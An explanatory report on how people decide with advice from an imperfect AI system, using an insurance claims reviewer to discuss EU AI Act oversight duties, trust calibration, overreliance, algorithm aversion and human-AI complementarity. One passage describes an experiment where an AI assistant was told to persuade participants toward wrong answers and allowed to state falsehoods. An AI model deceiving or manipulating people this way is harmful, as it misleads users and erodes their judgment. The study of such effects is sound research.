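# Supporting people who make decisions with an AI system that is not yet reliable

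## Why can some decisions not be handed over to a system that is still learning?

People in insurance offices, hospitals and public agencies now make many decisions with advice from an AI system. The system proposes an answer, and the person accepts or changes it and is responsible for the result. Researchers in computer science, law and human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines, which developed around cockpits and control rooms) have all studied this arrangement. All three fields have to deal with advice that is usually right, so ignoring it is wasteful, but wrong often enough that following it blindly does damage.

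Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company has to decide 1,000 claims for damaged cars, burst pipes and medical treatment. Each claim has a correct answer, either pay or refuse. An AI system working alone would get 850 right, compared with 800 for the reviewer working alone. The supplier replaces the system with an updated version every few months.

By those figures, the insurer should remove the reviewer, because it would then make 50 more correct decisions. That may well be right for some kinds of claim. Where it is not, the reason is partly the way such a system makes mistakes.

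A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, and changes when its maker retrains it or replaces it with a newer version. A conventional claims program might contain a line of code that refuses any claim filed more than 90 days after an accident. If that line is wrong, it affects every late claim, and an auditor can find it by reading the code. A learning system has no such line to find, because training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the system's answers match past examples. The trained system can still make mistakes, including on claims that look easy to a person.

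*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 418 members of the British public and a classifier that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. The classifier performs well, scoring a random melanoma as more suspicious than a random harmless mole about 95% of the time. Yet rotating a photograph slightly, blurring it or changing its brightness could greatly change the prediction for the same mole. The classifier could also be very confident and wrong, and the researchers included one such case in each of the five sets of images they showed participants.

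Overall accuracy gives little warning of where errors like these lie, because it does not show what the answers are based on. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on systems that combine several kinds of input, and reports that they often rely on whichever input was easiest to learn from. Some models that take both pictures and text largely ignore the picture. A claims system with this flaw could still reach 850 while barely using the photographs of the damage, and it would fail on the claims where the photograph contradicts the form.

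Updates change which claims the system gets wrong. Suppose the next version gets 870 claims right, 20 more than the current one. It may have fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones. A reviewer who had learned where the old version failed would then be guarding against 50 errors that no longer happen, with no warning of the 30 new ones.

### Reasons to keep a person in the decision

Errors in claims differ in how much harm they do, which a count of right answers doesn't reflect. Suppose that 10 of the system's 150 errors are refusals of urgent treatment, compared with 2 of the reviewer's 200, and that such a refusal does a hundred times the harm of an ordinary error. The system's errors then add up to 1,140 units of harm and the reviewer's to 398, so the reviewer is safer despite being less accurate. Whether an error can be reversed matters as much as its size, since an insurer can often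 recover money that it paid by mistake, while a treatment that comes two months late may be of no use.

The system also works only from the data it receives. The reviewer may know something that is not in the data because they spoke to the claimant that morning, or may remember that a flood closed the road to the garage. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) illustrates this gap with a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it without taking the weather into account. The path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

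Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the options, outcomes and goals are all known, from large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or unsettled. In a large-world problem, nobody has the correct answers to check the system against, so a statement that it is right 85% of the time has no clear meaning. Most insurance claims are close to small-world problems because the wording of the policy fixes the answer. A request to waive a missed deadline for a widower who was in hospital is closer to a large-world problem, because the answer depends on how the insurer weighs leniency against treating every customer alike. Past records can show how reviewers decided such requests, but not whether they should keep deciding them that way.

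Benk and Sokol consider the objection that the theory only needs better mathematics, since putting numbers on the values would turn the choice back into a calculation. They answer that the calculation works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. For insurance, the objection seems about half right. An insurer can put a price on delay or undetected fraud, and probably should, but a person has to set that price and defend it. Benk and Sokol also point out that acting on an AI recommendation is a form of delegation, and that choosing to delegate is a higher-level decision than deciding the claim itself. An insurer that hands over 900 of 1,000 claims still decides which 900 to hand over.

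An insurer may also have too little evidence that the system is more accurate than its reviewer. If the system got 850 of 1,000 past claims right, its true accuracy probably lies between 83% and 87% (a 95% confidence interval), which is clearly above the reviewer's 80%. If it got 85 of 100 right, the range is about 77% to 91%, and the system might be worse than the reviewer. For a rare type of claim, with 17 of 20 right, the range is 64% to 95%, so the insurer still knows very little about the system's accuracy on those claims. After each update, at least some of the checks have to be repeated, because the old results come from a version no longer in use. An insurer that hasn't tested the system sufficiently has a reason to keep its reviewer for now.

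Better systems and longer track records will weaken some of these reasons, starting with the lack of evidence, but they do not remove value judgments or legal duties.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

The best-known duty of this kind is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

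Article 14 also lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected performance. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware that people may follow such a system without thinking or rely on it too heavily, which the article calls automation bias. Researchers often define the term more narrowly, as the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over available contrary evidence. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this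 requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

These rules require that a person be able to step in, but not that a person decide every case. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong refusal when tired. Article 14 also does not specify what share of wrong outputs an overseer must catch. Measuring how strong the bias is in practice requires experiments.

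As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The regulation that postponed them, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives the new timetable. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU law already regulates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

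The reviewer's insurer would probably fall outside Article 14 even after December 2027. Annex III includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) states that this does not cover car or home insurance. It also does not cover claims management in health insurance, because checking whether a claim is valid under the policy is a different activity from assessing a customer's risk, although the draft states that the outcome of a claim might still affect the customer's enjoyment of the insurance. An official who uses a similar system to grant or withdraw sickness benefit on behalf of a public authority would be using a high-risk system. Two people doing nearly the same work may therefore have quite different legal protection, and the insurer's reasons for keeping its reviewer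 have to come mostly from the claims themselves. The guidelines are still a draft, and other law, such as national insurance law, may impose other duties.

### Performance support when the helper can be wrong

Keeping the reviewer and switching off the system would mean 50 fewer correct decisions, so the practical question is how to help a person who decides with the system's advice. Gloria Gery, an American training consultant, argued most fully in her 1991 book *Electronic Performance Support Systems* that companies should build help into the task, available when the worker needs it, instead of relying on courses beforehand. The term "performance support" still refers to this kind of help.

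McGraw and McGraw (1997), in *Wizards, Coaches, Advisors, and More*, describe linked kinds of computer-based guidance built into the normal working environment. They were responding to a shortage of training time, as companies cut staff and the remaining employees had more software to learn. A coach gives a hint that helps the worker past a small difficulty. A wizard asks for a few choices and then takes over steps of the task. An advisor gives reasoning and explanations so that a novice can decide more as an expert would. Tutors simulate the hardest tasks, and McGraw and McGraw would reserve them for fewer than a fifth of all tasks.

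The AI system on the reviewer's screen is, in these terms, an advisor. Older advisors drew on rules and information that people had compiled, and users could generally take the content as correct. When it was wrong, somebody fixed the entry once, for everyone. If an advisor is wrong on 150 claims in 1,000 and there is no list of which 150, the reviewer has to judge the advice as well as decide the claim. Novices, whom advisors were supposed to help most, are likely to be the least able to do that. McGraw and McGraw name the lack of any provision for updates as a common mistake in support projects, but updating a learning system can itself introduce new errors. Performance support for such a system therefore has to include help in judging its advice.

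### Trust, reliance and the four possible outcomes

Four terms for judging a helper come from research on automation by Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is underreliance, or neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse concerns managers and designers more than operators. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes it as automation imposed without regard to the people affected. An insurer that dismissed its reviewers solely on the basis of 850 against 800 could be an example.

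Both misuse and disuse of automation have done damage. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lee and See explain such failures through trust, which they treat as an attitude, the expectation that automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides behaviour when fully understanding a system is impractical, as it is for a reviewer who cannot inspect the system's settings. The aim is therefore to trust the system as much as its actual capability warrants, which on some claims means very little. Trust calibration is the effort to match trust to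 capability case by case.

Reliance is whether a person follows, checks or overrides the output, and it can differ from trust. A reviewer with 40 claims to clear before lunch may distrust the system but follow it anyway, while another may trust it but still check every refusal because an auditor will ask. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence about decisions. They may not measure trust cleanly either, since participants in a study by Ventura and colleagues had trouble distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

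The outcomes for reliance fit in a two-by-two table. The numbers are for one possible reviewer, who overrides the system on 170 of the 1,000 claims.

| | Reviewer follows the system | Reviewer overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| System right (850 claims) | Appropriate reliance: 765 correct decisions | Underreliance: 85 wrong decisions |
| System wrong (150 claims) | Overreliance: 65 wrong decisions | Appropriate override: 85 correct decisions |

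This reviewer ends with 850 correct decisions (765 plus 85), the same total as a colleague who accepted every answer without reading any claims. Mishra and colleagues make the general point that a team's accuracy does not show how its members rely on advice, because the same gain can come from adopting good advice more often or from telling good advice from bad. The first reviewer caught 85 of the system's errors and spoiled 85 of its correct answers, so catching more errors or spoiling fewer correct answers would raise the total above 850. The colleague has shown no skill at catching errors to build on. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* concludes that anyone who tests people should measure both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone.

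Appropriate reliance means following the system when that improves the decision and not when it makes the decision worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A low rate of overreliance does not by itself show that someone can do this, since anyone can reach zero by rejecting all advice.

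The table still slightly overstates the reviewer's overreliance. Overreliance means following a wrong answer when the person could have done better, and the reviewer might have got some of those 65 claims wrong unaided. To find out, an experimenter needs a blind judgment, which is a decision the person makes before seeing the system's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) scores reliance this way. A participant who drops a right first answer for wrong advice has over-relied, and one who keeps a wrong first answer against correct advice has relied too much on their own judgment. When the first answer already matches the advice, the method gives no information about reliance. The reviewer and the system can disagree only on claims that exactly one of them gets wrong. There are at most 150 plus 200, or 350, of these, so at least 650 of the 1,000 claims can't be used to measure the reviewer's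 reliance.

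## How do people respond to advice that is sometimes wrong?

The reviewer in the earlier example followed the system on 65 claims where it was wrong and overrode it on 85 where it was right. Experiments have found both kinds of mistake in large numbers of people. Which kind is more common seems to depend a good deal on whether people find out about the system's errors.

### Following wrong advice

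*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get help from an AI model. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model got them wrong almost every time.

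In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. A replication found 44% and 3%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, their accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for people without AI, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it. In one experiment that measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 76 with AI and 30 without.

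In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. These incentives made people with AI more careful. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule at every question, they asked for advice 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and their accuracy was 16% instead of 11%. They declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but paid participants without AI declined 41%. AI advice reduced declining just as much in the last experiment, where it appeared without anyone asking for it. Unpaid participants in that experiment declined 1% of questions with AI and 35% without it.

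Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. That goes a little too far, since participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail, and someone who has found AI reliable elsewhere has some reason to believe it here. A confidence of 76 in an answer they could not check is harder to defend. For the claims reviewer, saying "I don't know" would mean asking the claimant for another document or passing the file to a senior colleague. A screen that always shows an answer may make the reviewer less likely to do either.

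Experts working in their own field seem to resist wrong advice better, though not completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing.

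In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of all aided estimates. The figure must be higher as a share of the judgments that were initially correct. Yet the AI also reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Average accuracy can improve even when more decisions change for the worse than for the better. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without AI.

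For half of the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. The overturned estimates had an average error of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases that difference is only suggestive. A statistical model of all 560 estimates gives stronger evidence that time pressure had an effect. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

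### What feedback changes

Neither of these studies tested what happens when people find out that the advice was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant by text message. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the assistant's answer.

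| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had right and was sure of (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
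| One the participant had right and was sure of (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Feedback taught people to discount the bad assistant, but only partly. In Experiment 1, 61% still switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they were unsure of their first answer.

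Starting out confident also helped. Participants in Experiment 3 had been 95% sure, on average, of the correct answer that the assistant attacked. When feedback had shown them that the assistant was always wrong, only 21% gave up that answer, a figure the researchers could not clearly distinguish from chance. Without feedback, 48% gave it up. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance, so it does not show that bad assistants persuade better.

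Trust in the assistant mostly started high and fell as people saw errors. A fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. In the first conversation where participants disagreed with their adviser, they sided with the adviser 83% of the time if it was an AI and 50% of the time if it was a human.

Unlike an ordinary decision aid, the assistant in these experiments was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to say false things. Experiment 3 gives some idea of how much this matters, because some participants received only a one-line hint stating the answer. When the source had always been wrong and participants got no feedback, 16% of those who received a hint gave in to it, compared with 48% of those who had a conversation. A claims assistant that defends its recommendation when the reviewer questions it is more like the conversation, and is probably riskier when wrong than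 a screen that only displays "refuse", which is more like the hint.

Claims reviewers get feedback, but it tends to be late and one-sided. Customers may appeal when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, but they have no reason to complain when it wrongly pays one. A reviewer could therefore learn to doubt the system's refusals and never find out about its wrong payments.

### Rejecting good advice

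People who see errors can also lose too much trust. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast business students' performance from their application files. Some participants first saw 15 practice forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. Others saw how their own practice forecasts turned out, saw both, or had no practice. Participants then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. In other studies, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, or bet on another person's forecasts instead of their own.

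In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model made better forecasts than people did. People's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's when they were about students, and 90% to 97% more when they were about airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was generally true even of people who had seen it outperform them. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. The researchers call this reluctance to use the model algorithm aversion, and attribute much of it to people losing confidence faster in a model than in a human who makes the same mistake.

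Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were all advised that it was 163 pounds (the true figure was 164), and could then revise their guess. People who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for people who believed it came from other participants. The same happened with forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result for romantic attraction expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

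The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in the weight experiment had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had no experience of either forecaster also chose the model more often than the human. Aversion appeared among participants who had seen the model make mistakes.

The studies also differed in what they compared with the algorithm. Logg and colleagues mostly used advice from other people, whereas most of the 2015 studies used the participant's own judgment. When Logg and colleagues let participants choose between an algorithm and their own estimate, the preference for the algorithm weakened. But attachment to one's own opinion cannot be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

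"Appreciation" also overstates the result. These participants preferred algorithms to human advisers but still used them too little, moving only 45% of the way to a nearly perfect answer. Experienced professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

A claims reviewer could therefore show both patterns in the same week. When the reviewer knows the answer, the system's errors are easy to see and reduce trust. When the reviewer is unsure, the errors are hard to see, and Jones and colleagues found in all of their experiments that people who are unsure are easier to persuade. The reviewer may then distrust the system because of errors they caught before any harm was done, but still follow its advice when it makes harmful errors they don't notice.

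Letting people change an algorithm's answers is one way to reduce their aversion to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The claims reviewer's job already includes overriding the system. This may make the system more acceptable, but it also allowed the reviewer to replace 85 correct answers with wrong ones.

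### False alarms and misses

How people respond to wrong advice depends on the kind of error as well as the number of errors. Most of the evidence comes from older human-factors research on alarms and monitoring aids, which are much simpler than today's AI systems. An alarm can go off when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss).

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions while it is silent. Researchers on AI advice use "reliance" more broadly. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, because people start to ignore the alarm or respond slowly. Misses mainly weaken reliance in Meyer's sense, because people who have noticed a miss start checking for themselves while the alarm is silent, which takes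 attention away from other work.

The two kinds of behaviour are not fully separate. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 32 students tracked a target on a screen while an aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid that often missed failures affected only how much they relied on its silence. An aid prone to false alarms affected both that reliance and how they responded to its alarms, and it harmed overall performance more.

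Suppose that 200 of the reviewer's 1,000 claims should be refused, and that the system's 150 errors are 100 false alarms (good claims it recommends refusing) and 50 misses (bad claims it recommends paying). It then recommends 250 refusals, of which 150 are right, and 750 payments, of which 700 are right. Its overall accuracy is 85%, but its refusals are correct only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for its payments. A reviewer who checks the refusals will find that four in ten are wrong and may start paying all 250 of those claims, including the 150 that should be refused.

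The 50 wrong payments are a different problem, because people become more watchful after a miss only if they notice it. Rosbach and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias that correspond to these errors. A commission error is adopting a wrong output without examining it critically, and an omission error is overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors are more likely with the payments, since 93% of the payments are fine and nothing on the screen suggests a closer look.

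Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated a break-even reliability of about 70%, below which people generally did worse with the aid than without it. The aid's reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, presumably because they had less attention left for checking it.

The claims system is 85% accurate overall, well above the break-even point, but its refusals are 60% accurate, which is below it. This comparison is only a warning sign, because Wickens and Dixon's figure is for the overall accuracy of aids, mostly in monitoring tasks. The break-even point for a particular job must depend on how well the person does without help and how serious each kind of error is. An insurer should at least measure the accuracy of refusals and payments separately, because the reviewer can learn little about either from the overall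 figure.

### When experience does not change behaviour

Feedback helps only if people use it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how people's opinion of an AI changes from one answer to the next. It reanalysed data from an experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026), in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 rounds, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

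Biswas and colleagues compared these ratings with a standard calculation of how far a belief should move:

new belief = (S × old belief + number of successes) ÷ (S + number of successes + number of failures)

S is the strength of the old belief, measured in past cases. If the claims reviewer believes the system is right 85% of the time, and that belief is as strong as if it came from ten cases, one error should lower the estimate to 8.5 ÷ 11, or 77%. If the belief is as strong as if it came from 100 cases, the same error should lower the estimate only to 84%.

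On average, participants' ratings moved about half as far as the calculation required. But the ratings did not change at all after 67.3% of the rounds, and when they did change, they moved about 95% as far as they should have. The usual description, in which everybody learns a little too slowly, is therefore misleading. The 95% figure does not prove that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention, though, because leaving out the unchanged ratings is bound to raise it.

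People can therefore fail to adjust to the AI in three ways. A reviewer who sees the system wrongly refuse a flood claim may keep the same opinion of it. Another may become more doubtful, but by less than the error justifies. A third may become as doubtful as they should and still accept the next flood refusal, perhaps because checking takes too long. Biswas and colleagues suggest that running summaries of the system's record or prompts to reflect might help when people's opinions don't change. If someone's opinion changes but their behaviour doesn't, more evidence about the system will probably not help, and they need an easier way to act on their doubt.

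The experiments by Jones and colleagues show signs of the last fault. Participants who got no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet they switched to agree with it just as often. But they gave those ratings only at the end, so the doubt may have come too late to affect their choices.

The data on ratings have a similar weakness. An unchanged rating could mean an unchanged belief, or that the participant rounded to the nearest ten or did not bother to move the slider. As the example with 100 cases shows, it may be reasonable for a person with long experience of a system to leave the rating unchanged after one more error. It was probably not reasonable for most of the participants whose ratings never changed. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end, while the other participants'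 estimates improved from about 31 points off to 21.

### How realistic the experiments are

In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent studies of reliance and the tasks they used. They argue that human-computer interaction research largely neglects to reproduce realistic decisions. They also conclude that people need to engage with advice to rely on it well, and that this engagement is scarce and takes effort. A short experiment can easily misjudge how much effort, because participants have little else to do.

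The criticism applies to much of the evidence above. Answering film trivia for ten cents an answer is very different from deciding whether to pay for somebody's operation. Several of the experiments also used advice that was wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate at work. The AI gives the claims reviewer about 15 wrong answers in every 100 claims, over a period of months. None of these experiments replaced the AI with a new version partway through, as an update does.

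It is hard to say whether realistic conditions would increase or reduce overreliance. Reviewers know their subject and are accountable for their decisions, and Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability for accuracy reduced overreliance. But reviewers also get tired, and occasional errors are easy to miss. The pathology study comes closest to real work because it used practising experts and a real model, but Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a clinic comes from the number of cases, not a ten-second countdown.

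It is also unwise to compare the sizes of these effects, because each study measured something different: questions declined, answers abandoned, bets placed or distance moved towards a number. The directions of the effects are more trustworthy, especially for feedback, because Jones and colleagues found the same effect when they randomly assigned people to receive feedback. An insurer that wants to know how often its reviewers follow wrong advice will have to measure this on its own claims.

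## When does a person with an AI do better than either alone?

A researcher can compare a person who has AI advice with the same person working unaided, or with whichever is more accurate alone, the person or the AI. The choice makes a large difference. If a claims reviewer gets 800 of 1,000 claims right alone and 830 with advice, the advice has helped, but the reviewer still does worse than the system, which gets 850 right by itself.

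Researchers call an improvement on the unaided person augmentation. They speak of complementarity, or synergy, only when person and AI together beat the better of the two. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors:

errors of the pair < the smaller of (errors of the person alone, errors of the AI alone)

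Suppose an insurer's reviewer makes 200 errors alone and its AI system makes 150 on the same cases. To do better than either alone, the pair must make fewer than 150. Augmentation requires only that the pair do better than the reviewer, so fewer than 200 errors is enough. It is the more useful test where law, ethics or safety rules out letting the system decide alone. Elsewhere, an insurer that achieves only augmentation is paying a reviewer and getting worse results than the system would produce alone.

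### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

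Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of spread, so researchers can pool experiments that measured performance on different scales:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A correction then shrinks the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate it. If the number of claims reviewers get right had a standard deviation of 40, a g of 0.64 would mean about 26 more correct claims, and a g of −0.23 about 9 fewer. With a different standard deviation, the same g would mean a different number of claims.

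The 2024 average combines opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

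They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the hotel participants gained 14 points from the advice, compared with 9 for the bird participants. The hotel participants failed the test for complementarity mainly because the AI started 18 points ahead of them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the results, updating the analysis as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came from studies that also measured the AI alone. In those experiments, people with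 AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

The pattern of augmentation without complementarity has lasted since 2024, but the two estimates don't show that pairs have got worse. Their 95% confidence intervals, −0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18, overlap a great deal, and leaving out eight outlying experiments changes the newer figure to −0.20.

Vaccaro and colleagues state several limits. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and the results vary so much that the average predicts little about any particular workplace. The 54 experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, which can be a sign that disappointing results go unpublished. The AI agents may have missed or misread studies. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI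 model reached the same result for 90% of the screening decisions it rechecked and 83% of the decisions based on full papers. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments must have used models weaker than today's.

How the pair divides the work may matter more than the average suggests. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after getting input from the AI, and in most decision tasks both had worked out a complete answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to show whether such pairs generally do better or worse.

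The 2026 analysis, which has more evidence, found that experiments with some division of labour between the person and the AI showed larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.005) and better results compared with whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. An insurer could try dividing the work by having the system check dates, sums and policy wording while the reviewer judges whether the photographs fit the claimant's account.

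The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. A typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with this feedback. Compared with the better of the person and the AI working alone, pairs scored g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it.

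Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied feedback at random, so something other than feedback could explain the difference. The difference is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that people learn to discount a bad assistant only when they see the results. The averages therefore describe what people achieve with an unfamiliar system, and a reviewer with a year's experience and good feedback might do better.

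### Rescues and wrongful overrides

An insurer can check whether its own reviewer improves on its system by counting the system's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and the right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

correct decisions by the pair = correct answers by the system + wrong answers rescued − right answers overturned

A reviewer working with the system does better than the system alone only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose the system gets 850 of 1,000 answers right and the reviewer wrongly overturns 4% of those, or 34. The reviewer must then correct more than 34 of the 150 wrong answers. If they correct 40%, or 60, the pair gets 876 right, which is more than either would alone.

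Now suppose that the system improves and the reviewer's habits stay the same.

| System's right answers | Lost by overturning 4% | Wrong answers left to rescue | Rescues needed to beat the system | Pair's total if the reviewer rescues 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 34 | 150 | More than 34 (23%) | 876 |
| 950 | 38 | 50 | More than 38 (76%) | 932 |
| 990 | About 40 | 10 | Impossible | About 954 |

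The more accurate the system is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn. If the system gets 850 of 1,000 answers right, the person must correct its wrong answers at more than 5.7 times the rate at which they overturn its right ones to improve on the system. This factor is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so it rises to 19 when the system gets 950 right and 99 when it gets 990 right.

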